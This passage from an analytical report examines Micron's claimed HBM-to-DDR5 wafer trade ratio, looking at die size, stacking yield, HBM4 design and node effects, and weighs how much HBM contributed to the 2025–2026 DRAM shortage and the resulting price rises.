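| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |

(SemiAnalysis gives 87% for 12 layers at 99%, which seems to be a slip.)

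The formula assumes that every layer is equally easy to add, regardless of its position or the stack's height, which is not quite true. Stacks had to stay within 720 micrometres, so more layers meant thinner dies. According to Choe, Samsung's dies were 56 micrometres thick in 8-layer HBM3 and 37 in the 12-layer version, which comes to about 450 micrometres of DRAM silicon either way. Thinner dies bend and break more easily. Small tilts also add up, so a misalignment that is harmless in one layer can ruin the stack if several layers have it. If the success rate per layer fell from 99% in an 8-layer stack to 98% in a 12-layer stack, the yield would fall from 92% to 78%.

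The stacking method also matters. Hsu explains that Samsung and Micron press each layer into place at over 300°C, with a film between the dies. SK hynix had been stacking all the layers first, then melting the solder all at once at a lower temperature, which is faster and puts less stress on the dies. For 12-layer stacks, it added a gentler pressing step for each layer.

Losses would be far worse if makers stacked dies without testing them. With 12 untested dies, each 90% likely to work, only 28% of stacks would be free of bad dies. Makers therefore test the dies first and discard the bad ones, so at that yield they lose 10% of the dies rather than 72% of the stacks. SK hynix also tests the finished stack before it goes next to an expensive GPU.

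Patel, Xie and Bennett think that makers lose more at the die stage than in stacking. One reason is that an HBM die also has to work several layers up, where the voltage is lower. Another is that it is larger. If 95% of DDR5 dies are free of defects, about 90% (0.95²) of dies twice as large will be. Actual losses are lower than this calculation implies because makers can repair many defects by switching in spare rows of cells, but a larger die is still more likely to have a defect that they can't repair.

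### Getting from two to three

The factors below show one way Micron's ratio for a 12-layer stack could arise. Only the first comes from Micron; the others are illustrative.

| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM die twice as large as DDR5's | × 2 | 2.00 |
| Base die of equal area | × 13/12 | 2.17 |
| Stacking at 99% per layer | ÷ 0.886 | 2.44 |
| Lower yield of dies before stacking | ÷ 0.815 | 3.00 |

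If a good HBM3E stack contains 2.17 times as much silicon as the equivalent DDR5, a ratio of three implies that the two yield factors multiply to 72%. HBM3E's overall yield would then be 72% of DDR5's, or about 65% if 90% of DDR5 dies work.

Reports from the time make this believable. In 2024, TrendForce relayed a Business Korea story that SK hynix's HBM3E yield was better than the 60 to 70% the industry had assumed. TrendForce's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (May 2024) put HBM yields at around 50 to 60% and HBM's wafer area at 60% more than other DRAM's. If nearly all DDR5 dies worked, those two figures would give a ratio between 2.7 and 3.2 before counting the base die. If 90% worked, the ratio would be between 2.4 and 2.9.

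TrendForce's May figures also come out near three, but with a smaller die and a lower yield. The table shows the yield each die size would need.

| HBM3E die area relative to DDR5 | Overall yield relative to DDR5 needed for a ratio of three |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 51% |
| 1.6 | 58% |
| 2.0 | 72% |
| 2.4 | 87% |

Yields usually improve as a factory gains experience with a product. If HBM3E used three times the silicon mainly because of low yields, its ratio should have fallen within a year or two, and with a die factor of 1.6 it could have fallen as low as 1.7. If the larger die was the main cause, even a perfect yield would have left the ratio above two. Micron's public statements don't separate the effect of yield from that of die size, and its competitors' chips give only the rough range above.

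The breakdown also makes it hard to take literally Mehrotra's remark that the ratio was common across the industry. In 2024 SK hynix could produce HBM3E successfully, while Patel, Koch and Tanj called Samsung's HBM yields "shockingly poor". With a silicon factor of 2.17, a relative yield of 80% gives a ratio of 2.7 and one of 50% gives 4.3. Samsung also built its HBM3E on the older 1a node (TechInsights, *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Floorplan Analysis*, 2025), while SK hynix and Micron used 1b. Comparing dies on the same node removes the node difference but not the yield difference. A single figure for all three companies must be some kind of typical value, and Micron could hardly have known its rivals' exact yields.

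### Why the figure rose

The most mundane explanation is that only the wording changed. Three is more than two, so the statements don't contradict each other, and the factors cited in December already imply a ratio well above two. With a die twice as large, an 8-layer stack and a base die of equal area, the ratio is 2.25 before any yield loss. A relative yield of 75% raises it to exactly three. Mehrotra may have given investors a cautious minimum in December and an estimate in March.

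The words "in the same technology node" were also new in March. Micron was making HBM3E on 1-beta, its newest node in volume production, and some of its other DRAM on older nodes. If the December ratio compared HBM3E with DRAM from that mix of nodes, it would have been lower than a same-node ratio. As in the earlier example, a ratio of three drops to 2.3 if HBM is made on a node with 30% more bits per wafer, which would fit "more than two". But Micron's December remarks don't mention nodes, so there is no way to tell which comparison it made.

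Yield is another factor. In December Micron was still sending HBM3E samples to customers. By the March call it had begun volume production and booked its first revenue, so it had actual production to count. Wu said it takes more than two quarters to get from starting an HBM wafer to finishing the package, so a maker learns slowly how many good stacks it is getting. Also in March, TrendForce's *HBM Manufacturers Encounter Challenges in NVIDIA Quality Tests* (2024) relayed a South Korean report that low yields were making it difficult for HBM makers to meet Nvidia's standards.

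TrendForce's estimates also got worse that spring. In March, Wu had put HBM's yield 20 to 30% below DDR5's. Combined with a die 35 to 45% larger, that gives a ratio of about 1.7 to 2.1, or 1.8 to 2.2 counting a base die for every 12 layers. The May figures imply a ratio much closer to three. They may not be independent confirmation that yields were lower than people had expected, because TrendForce has to get such numbers largely from the industry, and Micron had been quoting three for two months by then. Micron also said in March that it had made "significant progress" on yields, which if anything should have pushed its own ratio down.

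The most likely explanation seems to be a change from a minimum to an estimate, perhaps helped by the first production data. There's no sign that the HBM3E chip itself changed in those three months.

The higher number also suited Micron. The company made both statements in the part of the call about supply, where it argued that HBM would leave less capacity for other memory. In June it added that tight supply would help restore the profits it needed to invest. That doesn't make the figure wrong, and the physical causes are real.

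Whether the ratio was two or three made a modest difference to supply at the time. Wu expected about 14% of DRAM wafer capacity to be equipped for HBM by the end of 2024. If makers used all of that capacity for HBM, total DRAM output in bits would be 7% lower at a ratio of two, and 9% lower at a ratio of three, than if every wafer went to DDR5.

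## 2025: HBM4 and the forecast of a higher ratio

In March 2024 Micron had said only that HBM4 would have a higher trade ratio than HBM3E. On the company's earnings call of 25 June 2025, Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, asked what ratio to expect, given that HBM4 has twice as many data wires. Mehrotra answered "greater than 3", compared with about 3 for HBM3E, and pointed to the larger die and higher performance. HBM4E's ratio would be higher still, taking the figure "from about 3 towards 4" over the three generations, according to *MU (2025 - Q3)*, a transcript of the call. The transcript's summary applies the move towards 4 to HBM4 alone, but Mehrotra was describing the whole progression from HBM3E to HBM4E, which is due in 2027.

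Mehrotra gave no die size or yield. Much of HBM4's design is public, though, and it shows why the die would have to grow.

### Twice as many wires, and faster ones

JEDEC published the HBM4 standard in April 2025. Its announcement on Business Wire gives a maximum of 8 gigabits per second on each of 2,048 wires:

2,048 wires × 8 gigabits per second ÷ 8 bits per byte = 2,048 GB per second

Micron ended up with much faster memory than it first planned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron's HBM4E heralds a new era of customized memory for AI GPUs*. The June 2025 figures below come from Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), and the September figures come from its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025).

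| Micron's HBM4 | Speed per wire (gigabits per second) | Bandwidth per stack (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Early plan | about 6.4 | 1,640 |
| June 2025 | about 8 (implied by the bandwidth) | over 2,000 |
| September 2025 | over 11 | over 2,800 |

In *Q&A with Micron's VP and GM of Memory*, Cutress (2026) asked Micron's Praveen Vaidyanathan about Nvidia's requests for memory faster than the JEDEC standard, and Vaidyanathan said a few other customers were asking for it too. Samsung (2026) announced a higher speed than Micron, with mass production in February at 11.7 gigabits per second and up to 13 possible. At 13, the memory would deliver about 3,300 GB per second.

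Micron began volume shipments of HBM4 in the first quarter of 2026. Its 12-layer stack holds 36 GB, the same as its 12-layer HBM3E, and has 2.3 times the bandwidth by Micron's comparison. Most of that gain comes from doubling the number of wires, and the rest comes from running each one about 15% faster.

Mehrotra gave the ratio as "greater than 3" in June 2025, when Micron's bandwidth figure was still 2,000 GB per second. Micron hasn't said whether reaching 2,800 GB per second required a larger die, or whether the June ratio already allowed for it.

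### What the bandwidth costs in area

The interface belongs to the whole stack, but the DRAM dies have to supply the data. In HBM3E, dies work in groups of four, so each one feeds 256 of the 1,024 wires. If HBM4 keeps groups of four, each die feeds 512 wires and delivers

512 wires × 11 gigabits per second ÷ 8 bits per byte = 704 GB per second

The number of banks fits this assumption. JEDEC doubled the independent channels in a stack from 16 to 32, or from four to eight per die. ServeTheHome reported from Micron's slides that the banks per die also doubled, from 128 to 256. Each channel therefore still has 32 banks.

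| Per die | DDR5 | HBM3E | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data wires | 8 | 256 | 512 |
| Bandwidth (GB per second) | 8 | 256 to 314 | 704 |
| Banks | 32 | 128 | 256 |
| Bank size in a 24-gigabit die (megabits) | 768 | 192 | 96 |

An HBM4 bank holds half as much data as an HBM3E bank, so the circuits that every bank needs take up a larger share of the die. The data paths also take up more area, because a die needs around 5,600 internal lines if each still carries about 1 gigabit per second, compared with 2,000 for the slowest HBM3E. Running the lines faster would save some of that area but use more power.

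Power consumption is already a problem. Micron says HBM4 uses over 20% less energy per bit than HBM3E, measured at similar speeds. But an HBM4 stack at full speed transfers 2.3 times as many bits per second, so it would still draw up to 1.8 times as much power. It therefore needs more room for supply wires.

The number of signal TSVs also increases. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*, review a paper on HBM4 that Samsung presented at a chip design conference. They describe the number of TSVs as double that of HBM3E in one place and four times as high in another. Either increase takes up more room, which Samsung made by moving to a newer DRAM node with smaller cells. It therefore used at least part of the node's density gain for bandwidth instead of a smaller die or more gigabytes.

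Taller stacks have a much smaller effect on the ratio and could not by themselves raise it from three to four. The standard allows up to 16 layers, and Micron was sending customers samples of a 16-layer, 48 GB stack by March 2026. Using one base die for 16 DRAM dies instead of 12 saves a little silicon, but each of the four extra layers can introduce a fault. At a 99% success rate per layer, a good 16-layer stack needs about 2% more silicon per bit than a 12-layer one, and at 98% it needs 6% more.

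The base die performs more functions in HBM4, but it hasn't necessarily become larger relative to the DRAM dies. According to ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Samsung's engineers said that the DRAM stack above mostly determines the footprint of the whole assembly. Most of a standard base die is wiring, so it can hold more circuits without getting bigger.

For a GPU, HBM4 is still a better use of a wafer than HBM3E. Even if its ratio were as high as four, a 36 GB stack would take a third more silicon than the HBM3E version but deliver 2.3 times the bandwidth, so each wafer would provide about 1.7 times as much bandwidth.

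### Three makers, three designs

Micron made the cautious choice to build HBM4's DRAM on 1-beta, the node it used for HBM3E. Mehrotra told analysts in June 2025 that this capacity was "fungible" with the rest of Micron's products, meaning the company could move wafers between HBM and other memory. Micron also makes the base die in its own factories, on what it calls an advanced CMOS process (CMOS is the ordinary kind of circuit in logic chips).

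Samsung skipped a node, going from 1a in its HBM3E to 1c in its HBM4. It makes the HBM4 base die on its own 4-nanometre logic line. Ahmad and colleagues credit this combination with very high speeds, but it was expensive and difficult to make. By their account, only around half of Samsung's 1c output worked in 2025, though the yield was improving. SK hynix buys its base die from TSMC, which makes it on the older and cheaper N12 process.

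These choices make it even harder to apply one ratio to the whole industry. Samsung's HBM4 may well use less wafer area per bit than its HBM3E did, because its cells are two nodes smaller. Its trade ratio could still rise, since DDR5 on 1c is smaller too. The poor yield on 1c partly cancels out in the ratio because it reduces the output of both products, although defects reduce the yield of large HBM dies more than that of small DDR5 dies.

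Micron will change both the base die and the DRAM dies for HBM4E. It said in September 2025 that TSMC would make the base dies for both standard and customized versions. Manish Bhatia, Micron's operations chief, confirmed this in May 2026 and said the DRAM would move to 1-gamma, according to TrendForce's *Micron More Upbeat on Outlook, Reportedly Sets 2027 HBM4E Ramp with TSMC* (2026). Moving the base die to TSMC should save Micron nearly 8% of the wafer area in a 12-layer stack, if the base die is as large as a DRAM die. If Micron counts base dies in its ratio and the ratio still rises with HBM4E, the DRAM dies must account for more than the whole increase, because they must also offset that saving.

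### How a newer node can raise the ratio

A newer node shrinks the memory cells in both products, but the ratio stays the same only if everything else on the HBM die shrinks as fast as the DDR5 die does. TSVs don't shrink that fast, because their spacing depends on how finely the maker can etch holes and join dies. The wide data paths and power wiring are also hard to shrink when each generation has to carry more data.

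Micron says 1-gamma gives 30% more bits per unit of area than 1-beta, so a DDR5 die shrinks from an area of 1.00 to 0.77. Suppose an HBM die of the same capacity starts at 2.00, with 1.00 for what a DDR5 die also contains and 1.00 for the additional banks, data paths and TSVs. The table shows the results of three assumptions about that second part.

| | DDR5 area | HBM area | HBM ÷ DDR5 |
|---|---|---|---|
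| Old node | 1.00 | 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.00 | 2.0 |
| New node, additional circuits shrink equally | 0.77 | 0.77 + 0.77 = 1.54 | 2.0 |
| New node, additional circuits stay the same size | 0.77 | 0.77 + 1.00 = 1.77 | 2.3 |
| New node, additional circuits grow by 15% | 0.77 | 0.77 + 1.15 = 1.92 | 2.5 |

In the last row, each HBM bit takes 4% less silicon, but the area ratio still rises from 2.0 to 2.5. If yield losses and the base die multiply both figures by 1.5, as in the earlier breakdown of HBM3E, the trade ratio rises from 3 to about 3.75. The split between the two parts and the 15% are invented, but the example shows that the ratio can move "towards 4" even if HBM needs less silicon per bit, as long as DDR5 improves faster.

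The node effect can't explain the first step of Micron's forecast, from HBM3E to HBM4. Micron makes both on its 1-beta node, and DDR5 on 1-beta is no smaller than it was in 2024. When both are compared with DDR5 on that node, HBM4's ratio can exceed HBM3E's only if its die is larger or its yield is lower. Mehrotra cited the larger die. The node effect would begin with HBM4E.

Comparing different nodes could also produce a number close to four, like the 3.9 in the earlier example. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) forecast that 1-gamma would supply most of the company's DRAM bits in the second half of 2026, while HBM4 stayed on 1-beta. Mehrotra did not repeat "in the same technology node" in his June answer, so he may have been comparing HBM4 with DDR5 on 1-gamma. But that reading fits badly with Micron's expectation that HBM4E will have a higher ratio than HBM4,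 because the node mismatch is greatest for HBM4 and disappears when HBM4E moves to 1-gamma.

### Repeated statements, few new numbers

Micron's executives discussed the ratio again several times over the following year. The first statement is in the prepared remarks for the December 2025 earnings call. MarketBeat summarized a February 2026 statement by Mark Murphy, the chief financial officer. Otto (2026), in *Micron*, dates Bhatia's statement to an investor conference on 20 May. TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026) reports the last statement, by Sumit Sadana, an executive vice president.

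| Date | Speaker | Current ratio | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Mehrotra | about 3 for HBM3E | above 3 for HBM4, higher for HBM4E, "towards 4" |
| December 2025 | Mehrotra | 3 | rising |
| February 2026 | Murphy | around 3 for HBM3 | rising with HBM4, HBM4E and HBM5 |
| May 2026 | Bhatia | more than 3 for HBM | rising |
| August 2026 | Sadana | 3 for HBM3E | nearly 4 by HBM4E |

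Micron never gave a more precise figure for HBM4 than "greater than 3", which could mean 3.1 or 3.8. The change from "3" in December to "more than 3" in May doesn't necessarily show an increase. Micron had started shipping HBM4 between the two statements, so Bhatia may have had a mixture of products in mind, and he compared HBM with "conventional DRAM", whereas Mehrotra had used DDR5.

The figure for HBM3E is more informative because it didn't change. Micron put it at "approximately three" in March 2024 and still did in August 2026, although yields had improved in between. Mehrotra said in June 2025 that the yield of 12-layer HBM3E was rising faster than that of the 8-layer version had. Better yields should have lowered the ratio, so its stability suggests that die area matters more. But this evidence is weak, because Micron may simply not have updated a round number, and the switch to 12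 layers would have offset some of the improvement in yield.

When Micron reported results for the quarter that ended around the start of June 2026, it named a higher trade ratio as one of two sources of near-term pressure on its cost per DRAM bit, according to Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*. HBM4 production was growing quickly by then. Because a rising cost per bit is unwelcome news for shareholders, this statement is somewhat better evidence of a real increase than a remark about how scarce memory will be. However, it didn't include a number, and a larger share of HBM in Micron's output would raise the average cost per bit even at a constant ratio.

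### How large an HBM4 die might be

No measured die size or trade ratio for HBM4 appears to be public. SemiAnalysis sells estimates of density and yield for each maker, and TechInsights sells its study of Micron's HBM3E package, but neither has made a figure for HBM4 public. I-Connect007's *JEDEC Approaches Finalization of HBM4 Standard, Eyes Future Innovations* says that HBM4 has a larger physical footprint than HBM3. The larger footprint leaves room for a larger die but doesn't show how much of that room the makers use.

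Micron's Hot Chips slides offer a rough estimate. ServeTheHome described one slide as saying that a typical GPU package with eight 12-layer HBM4 stacks comes to over 12,000 square millimetres, and that the memory silicon can exceed eight times the area of the GPU die. Eight stacks contain 96 DRAM dies and eight base dies. The description doesn't make clear what the total includes, so the table shows results for three interpretations. Each is compared with a 24-gigabit DDR5 die, which would occupy 57 square millimetres at the density of SK hynix's 1b node, the closest equivalent to 1-beta with a published measurement.

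| What the 12,000 mm² covers | Area per die | Relative to DDR5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, DRAM dies and base dies | 103 mm² | 1.8 |
| DRAM dies and base dies | 115 mm² | 2.0 |
| DRAM dies only | 125 mm² | 2.2 |

Since the figure on the slide was "over" 12,000, these are minimums. The size of SK hynix's HBM4 package probably limits the die to about 2.4 times the size of DDR5's, the same limit it set for HBM3E. A die 1.8 to 2.4 times as large as DDR5's gives a trade ratio between 2.7 and 3.6, assuming a base die of equal size and the same yield losses as in the HBM3E breakdown.

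Micron's "greater than 3" is well within that range, but the range also allows for no increase from HBM3E. The estimate for HBM3E was a die 1.5 to 2.4 times as large as DDR5's, so the two ranges overlap almost completely. Market totals don't show whether the ratio rises with HBM4, because TrendForce's forecast for the end of 2026, which implies a ratio of about 2.9, combines all generations of HBM.

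HBM4 probably can't reach a ratio of four unless its yields are poor. Even with the largest die that fits, its overall yield would have to be as low as 65% of DDR5's, and Bhatia said in May 2026 that HBM4 yields were improving faster than expected. HBM4E could reach four more easily. On 1-gamma, a 24-gigabit DDR5 die would shrink to about 44 square millimetres. At a relative yield of 72%, and with the base die coming from TSMC, an HBM4E die of the same capacity would need to be about 127 square millimetres for the ratio to reach four. A die of that size would fit in the HBM4 package and be only slightly larger than the highest of the three HBM4 estimates.

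## Late 2025 to summer 2026: the DRAM shortage and rising prices

On 17 December 2025 Mehrotra told investors that the industry's memory supply would stay well short of demand "for the foreseeable future". Micron said growing HBM orders made the shortage worse "due to the 3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5". Tom's Hardware went further in August 2026 and attributed the year's record PC memory prices to the growing silicon cost of HBM. HBM does take wafers from other memory, and a short formula gives the number of bits lost. But orders for ordinary server memory also surged in those months.

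### What other buyers lose

Suppose a factory makes one unit of memory when it uses all its wafers for DDR5. If it moves a share s of the wafers to HBM, the remaining wafers make 1 − s and the HBM wafers make s/R. Total output therefore falls by

$$s\left(1-\frac{1}{R}\right)$$

Moving 10% of wafers to HBM reduces total bit output by 6.7% at a trade ratio of 3 and by 7.5% at a ratio of 4. The difference looks small because the formula keeps the number of HBM wafers fixed. If customers want a fixed number of HBM bits instead, going from a ratio of 3 to 4 takes a third more HBM wafers.

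PC buyers lose more supply than the formula gives because PCs can't use HBM. The supply of all other DRAM falls by the full share s.

TrendForce forecast that HBM will take 22% of DRAM wafers by the end of 2026, and also gave figures for the years before and after. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the shares.

| End of | HBM's share of wafers | HBM's share of bits | Implied ratio | Total bits lost to HBM |
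|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 | 11% |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 | 14% |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 | 20% |

The ratio seems to rise between 2025 and 2026, but rounding could explain most of the increase, since the 2025 shares are consistent with any ratio from 2.3 to 2.8.

Other estimates of HBM's share are harder to use. According to TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025), the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times calculated that AI would take nearly 20% of DRAM capacity in 2026. The newspaper counted each gigabyte of HBM as four of standard DRAM, a higher ratio than Micron has claimed for any HBM now on sale, and included graphics memory at a ratio of 1.7. Naji wrote in January 2026 that SK hynix puts more than half of its DRAM wafers into HBM, which is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's 18% for the whole market. If SK hynix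 runs about a third of the industry's wafers, half of them would be about 17% of the industry total, leaving almost nothing for Samsung's and Micron's HBM.

### Contract prices from October 2025

Large buyers pay contract prices, which they usually negotiate with memory makers each quarter. The 2026 increases that Tom's Hardware and others quoted match TrendForce's forecasts for conventional DRAM, which is all DRAM except HBM. TrendForce forecast increases of 90 to 95% for the first quarter (*Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded*, 2026), 58 to 63% for the second (*AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*, 2026) and 13 to 18% for the third (*AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26*, 2026).

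TrendForce also reported actual results for two of the quarters. *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) covers the fourth quarter of 2025, which *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) had forecast in October. *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) covers the first quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | First forecast | Revised forecast | Actual increase |
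|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 8–13% | 18–23% | 45–50% |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60% | 90–95% | 93–98% |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | | |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | | |

The three forecasts for 2026, compounded, would raise DRAM prices to between 3.4 and 3.75 times their late-2025 level. Using the actual first-quarter increase barely changes this. But prices were already high in late 2025, and they rose to between 5.0 and 5.7 times their level in summer 2025.

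Revenue figures support the second-quarter forecast. DRAM revenue rose from $53.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $154.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). This was a 2.9-fold increase, while conventional DRAM prices rose 3.0- to 3.2-fold. Bit shipments grew modestly in the second quarter, so most of that quarter's revenue growth came from higher prices.

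HBM got cheaper in 2026. Makers fix its price for a year at a time, and they negotiated many 2026 contracts before the shortage. SK hynix, which ships the highest proportion of HBM, therefore gained least from the rise in DRAM prices. Its DRAM revenue grew by 38% in the second quarter, while Samsung's and Micron's grew by about 65%.

Prices rose more slowly in the third quarter even though supply hadn't caught up with demand. TrendForce explained that PC and phone makers had reached the limit of what they could afford, and that long-term agreements covered part of server purchases. Simon Chen, chairman of the memory module maker ADATA, said suppliers had told customers to expect steeper increases, of 20 to 30%, according to TrendForce's *Memory Rally Extends as ADATA Reportedly Sees Q3 DRAM Prices Up 20-30%* (2026).

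### PCs, phones and AI servers

Tom's Hardware found a mainstream 32 GB set of DDR5 modules selling for about $392 in August 2026, up from $110 to $140 a year earlier. A 128 GB set cost over $3,399, about six times as much as the year before. The 32 GB set works out at about $12 per gigabyte. In January, Naji had estimated that Nvidia paid around $13 per gigabyte for the HBM3E on its B300 GPU. Ordinary memory in shops therefore cost about as much per gigabyte as HBM had a few months earlier, although shop prices include margins that bulk prices don't.

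HP's finance chief, Karen Parkhill, said in February that memory and storage would make up about 35% of the cost of parts in the company's PCs for the year, compared with 15–18% a quarter earlier. Tom's Hardware attributed the whole 35% to DRAM, but Parkhill's figure, as quoted in PC Gamer's *HP warns that memory now makes up around 35% of the cost*, includes storage. If the other parts cost the same as before, HP was paying 2.5 to 3 times as much for memory and storage per PC, which raised the total cost of parts by 26 to 31%.

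Gartner's *Surging Memory Costs Will Reduce Global PC and Smartphone Shipments in 2026* (2026) forecast in February that PC shipments would fall 10.4% over the year and PC prices would rise 17%. Gartner expected memory to peak at 23% of the cost of a PC's parts, and laptops under $500 to disappear by 2028. It assumed that the combined price of DRAM and solid-state drives would rise 130% by the end of the year. By June, contract prices for both had risen more than that, according to TrendForce's figures.

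PC sales held up at first because customers bought early. The market research firm IDC (2026) reported that shipments grew 3% in the first quarter and forecast a 20% drop in the fourth. In the second quarter, shipments fell 4.9% from a year earlier, to 68.2 million. Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) report in *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* that revenue still rose because PC makers were raising prices faster than demand was falling.

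The shortage hurt sales of cheap phones most. Memory accounts for over 65% of the cost of parts in the least expensive models (Popal, Kaur and colleagues, *Global Smartphone Shipments Fall 6.7% in Q2 2026*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Apple and Samsung, which had secured memory early, sold more phones than a year earlier, while Xiaomi's shipments fell 26%. By August, IDC expected the average phone price to rise 27.6% for the year, to $581 (*Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, 2026). About 173 million phones under $100 had shipped in 2025, and sales of these phones fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026.

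Memory is the largest cost in AI chips too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% to 63% of component spending for AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Naji estimates that the HBM on one B300 GPU costs $3,800 and that the same capacity on its successor, Rubin, costs $4,800.

AI servers also use a lot of ordinary DRAM, which exposed them to the quarterly price rises. Nvidia's GB300 unit combines two B300 GPUs with a processor that has up to 480 GB of low-power DRAM. At Naji's average price for non-HBM memory in late 2025, 480 GB would have cost about $1,800. If its price rose in line with other conventional DRAM, the same amount would have cost more than $5,500 by mid-2026. That increase would have raised the unit's memory bill by about 40%, even if the price of HBM did not change.

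### How much of the shortage comes from HBM

The table below starts from TrendForce's forecast for the end of 2026 and changes one assumption at a time. It keeps the total number of wafers fixed and uses a trade ratio of 3 unless otherwise noted.

| Assumption | Wafers left for other DRAM, out of 100 | Supply of other DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce's forecast | 78 | |
| HBM keeps its share from the end of 2025 | 82 | 5% more |
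| HBM needs no more silicon per bit than DDR5 | 93 | 19% more |
| No HBM at all | 100 | 28% more |
| Ratio rises to 4, same number of HBM bits | 71 | 9% less |

The third row shows the effect of the silicon penalty alone. Without it, PC, phone and server buyers would have nearly a fifth more memory, which is a lot in a market where bits grow by about 20% a year. But HBM was already in production before late 2025, and its growth during 2026 reduces the memory available to other buyers by only about 5%.

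The supply of ordinary memory grew. Micron expected the industry to ship around 20% more DRAM bits in 2026 than in 2025. With HBM rising from 8% to 9% of those bits, the supply of other DRAM would grow by about 19%; Naji's model gives 17%. Prices still tripled, so demand at the old prices must have grown much faster than supply.

The timing also counts against HBM as the main trigger. Wu had expected HBM to take up about 14% of wafer capacity by the end of 2024, so its share has grown by roughly four percentage points a year. In Naji's figures, the average price of non-HBM DRAM stayed almost flat at about $2.60 per gigabyte over the first half of 2025, then rose to $3.01 in the third quarter and an estimated $3.79 in the fourth.

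Analysts who knew the trade ratio also failed to predict the price rise. Naji used Micron's ratio of three and forecast DRAM revenue of $66 billion for the second quarter of 2026, less than half the actual figure.

Prices for NAND flash, which stores data without power in solid-state drives, offer a rough comparison. Flash is not part of an HBM stack, so the trade ratio doesn't apply to it. TrendForce forecast flash contract prices to rise by 55 to 60%, 70 to 75% and 10 to 15% in the first three quarters of 2026, which compounds to about three times their starting level, not far below the increase for DRAM. The comparison is imperfect because makers were converting some flash production lines to DRAM. Still, AI data centres were buying large amounts of both, and heavy demand seems to have been enough to triple flash prices without a silicon penalty.

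HBM's 5% still matters, because a small shortfall in memory can cause a large price increase. PC makers can't ship machines without memory, and factories can't quickly make more of it. In the second quarter PC shipments fell only 4.9% from a year earlier, although contract prices had roughly tripled in six months. If demand for all DRAM is that insensitive to price, a few per cent more supply or a few per cent less demand might have prevented much of the rise. The price increase therefore can't be divided into separate percentages for each cause.

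### Orders for ordinary server memory

Buyers still had more bargaining power than suppliers in May 2025, when Nvidia opened talks on its HBM purchases for 2026. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) dates the shift toward suppliers to the third quarter. AI servers were being deployed faster than expected, and the large cloud companies began to stock up on DDR5 and plan their purchases for 2026 and 2027.

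TrendForce later said that orders spread beyond AI servers because cloud companies bought more general-purpose servers as they shifted effort from training models to running them for users. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, do much of this work on ordinary processors with DDR5 modules. Between its September and December 2025 calls, Micron raised its estimate of the year's growth in server shipments from 10% to the high teens, and its estimate of growth in demand for DRAM bits from the high teens to the low 20s.

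Some of this was buying ahead. Cloud companies negotiated annual supply agreements with the memory makers, and several American ones signed multi-year agreements that limit price increases, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). HP also secured long-term agreements and built up stocks. Each buyer acted sensibly, but together they took memory off the market before they needed it. It is hard to tell how much of the demand in early 2026 was for memory that servers would use that year.

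These orders took wafers from PCs and phones, much as HBM did. TrendForce reported in March and again in July 2026 that makers were moving capacity to server memory because it was more profitable, leaving less for PCs. The makers also used what TrendForce calls catch-up pricing, raising the prices of other kinds of DRAM to narrow the gap with server memory. PC memory could therefore become more expensive even as TrendForce lowered its estimates of PC demand.

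By December 2025 some makers were shifting capacity towards DDR5, because HBM was losing its advantage in revenue per wafer. But makers could not easily switch most HBM wafers to other memory. Micron, for example, had already agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 HBM supply.

AI caused most of the shortage, but the extra silicon that HBM needs accounts for only part of AI's effect. Cloud companies would still have bought DDR5 for their servers even if GPU memory had needed no more silicon than DDR5.

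### Cuts after the 2022 slump

DRAM makers entered the boom with less capacity than they might have had. According to Naji, average DRAM prices fell by more than 40% in the slump that began in the third quarter of 2022, and the large makers quickly cut production, which stabilized prices about a year later.

In March 2024, Micron expected to end its fiscal year with over a tenth less wafer capacity than at its 2022 peak, and it called the reduction "an industrywide phenomenon". It was also spending less on new equipment than the year before and promised investors that it would "continue to exercise supply and capex discipline".

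Losing a tenth of the whole industry's DRAM wafers would be close to losing the 11% of bits that the industry gave up to make HBM at the end of 2025. The comparison overstates the harm from the cuts, because makers lost much of the capacity by converting lines to newer, denser nodes. But a maker can build new lines while converting old ones, and Micron, which had only just returned to profit, chose not to build much.

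By 2026 that choice was hard to reverse. Clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, take years to build, so TrendForce expected makers to get most of the year's extra bits from newer manufacturing processes and only small gains from additional wafers. In December 2025 Micron raised its spending plan for fiscal 2026 from $18 billion to $20 billion, but its first new American factory would not produce wafers until mid-2027.

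The growth of HBM and the earlier cuts made each other's effects worse. In 2023, makers could expand HBM production with spare wafers, but by late 2025 they had none left and had to take any wafer for HBM from another product.

### Allegations of coordinated cuts

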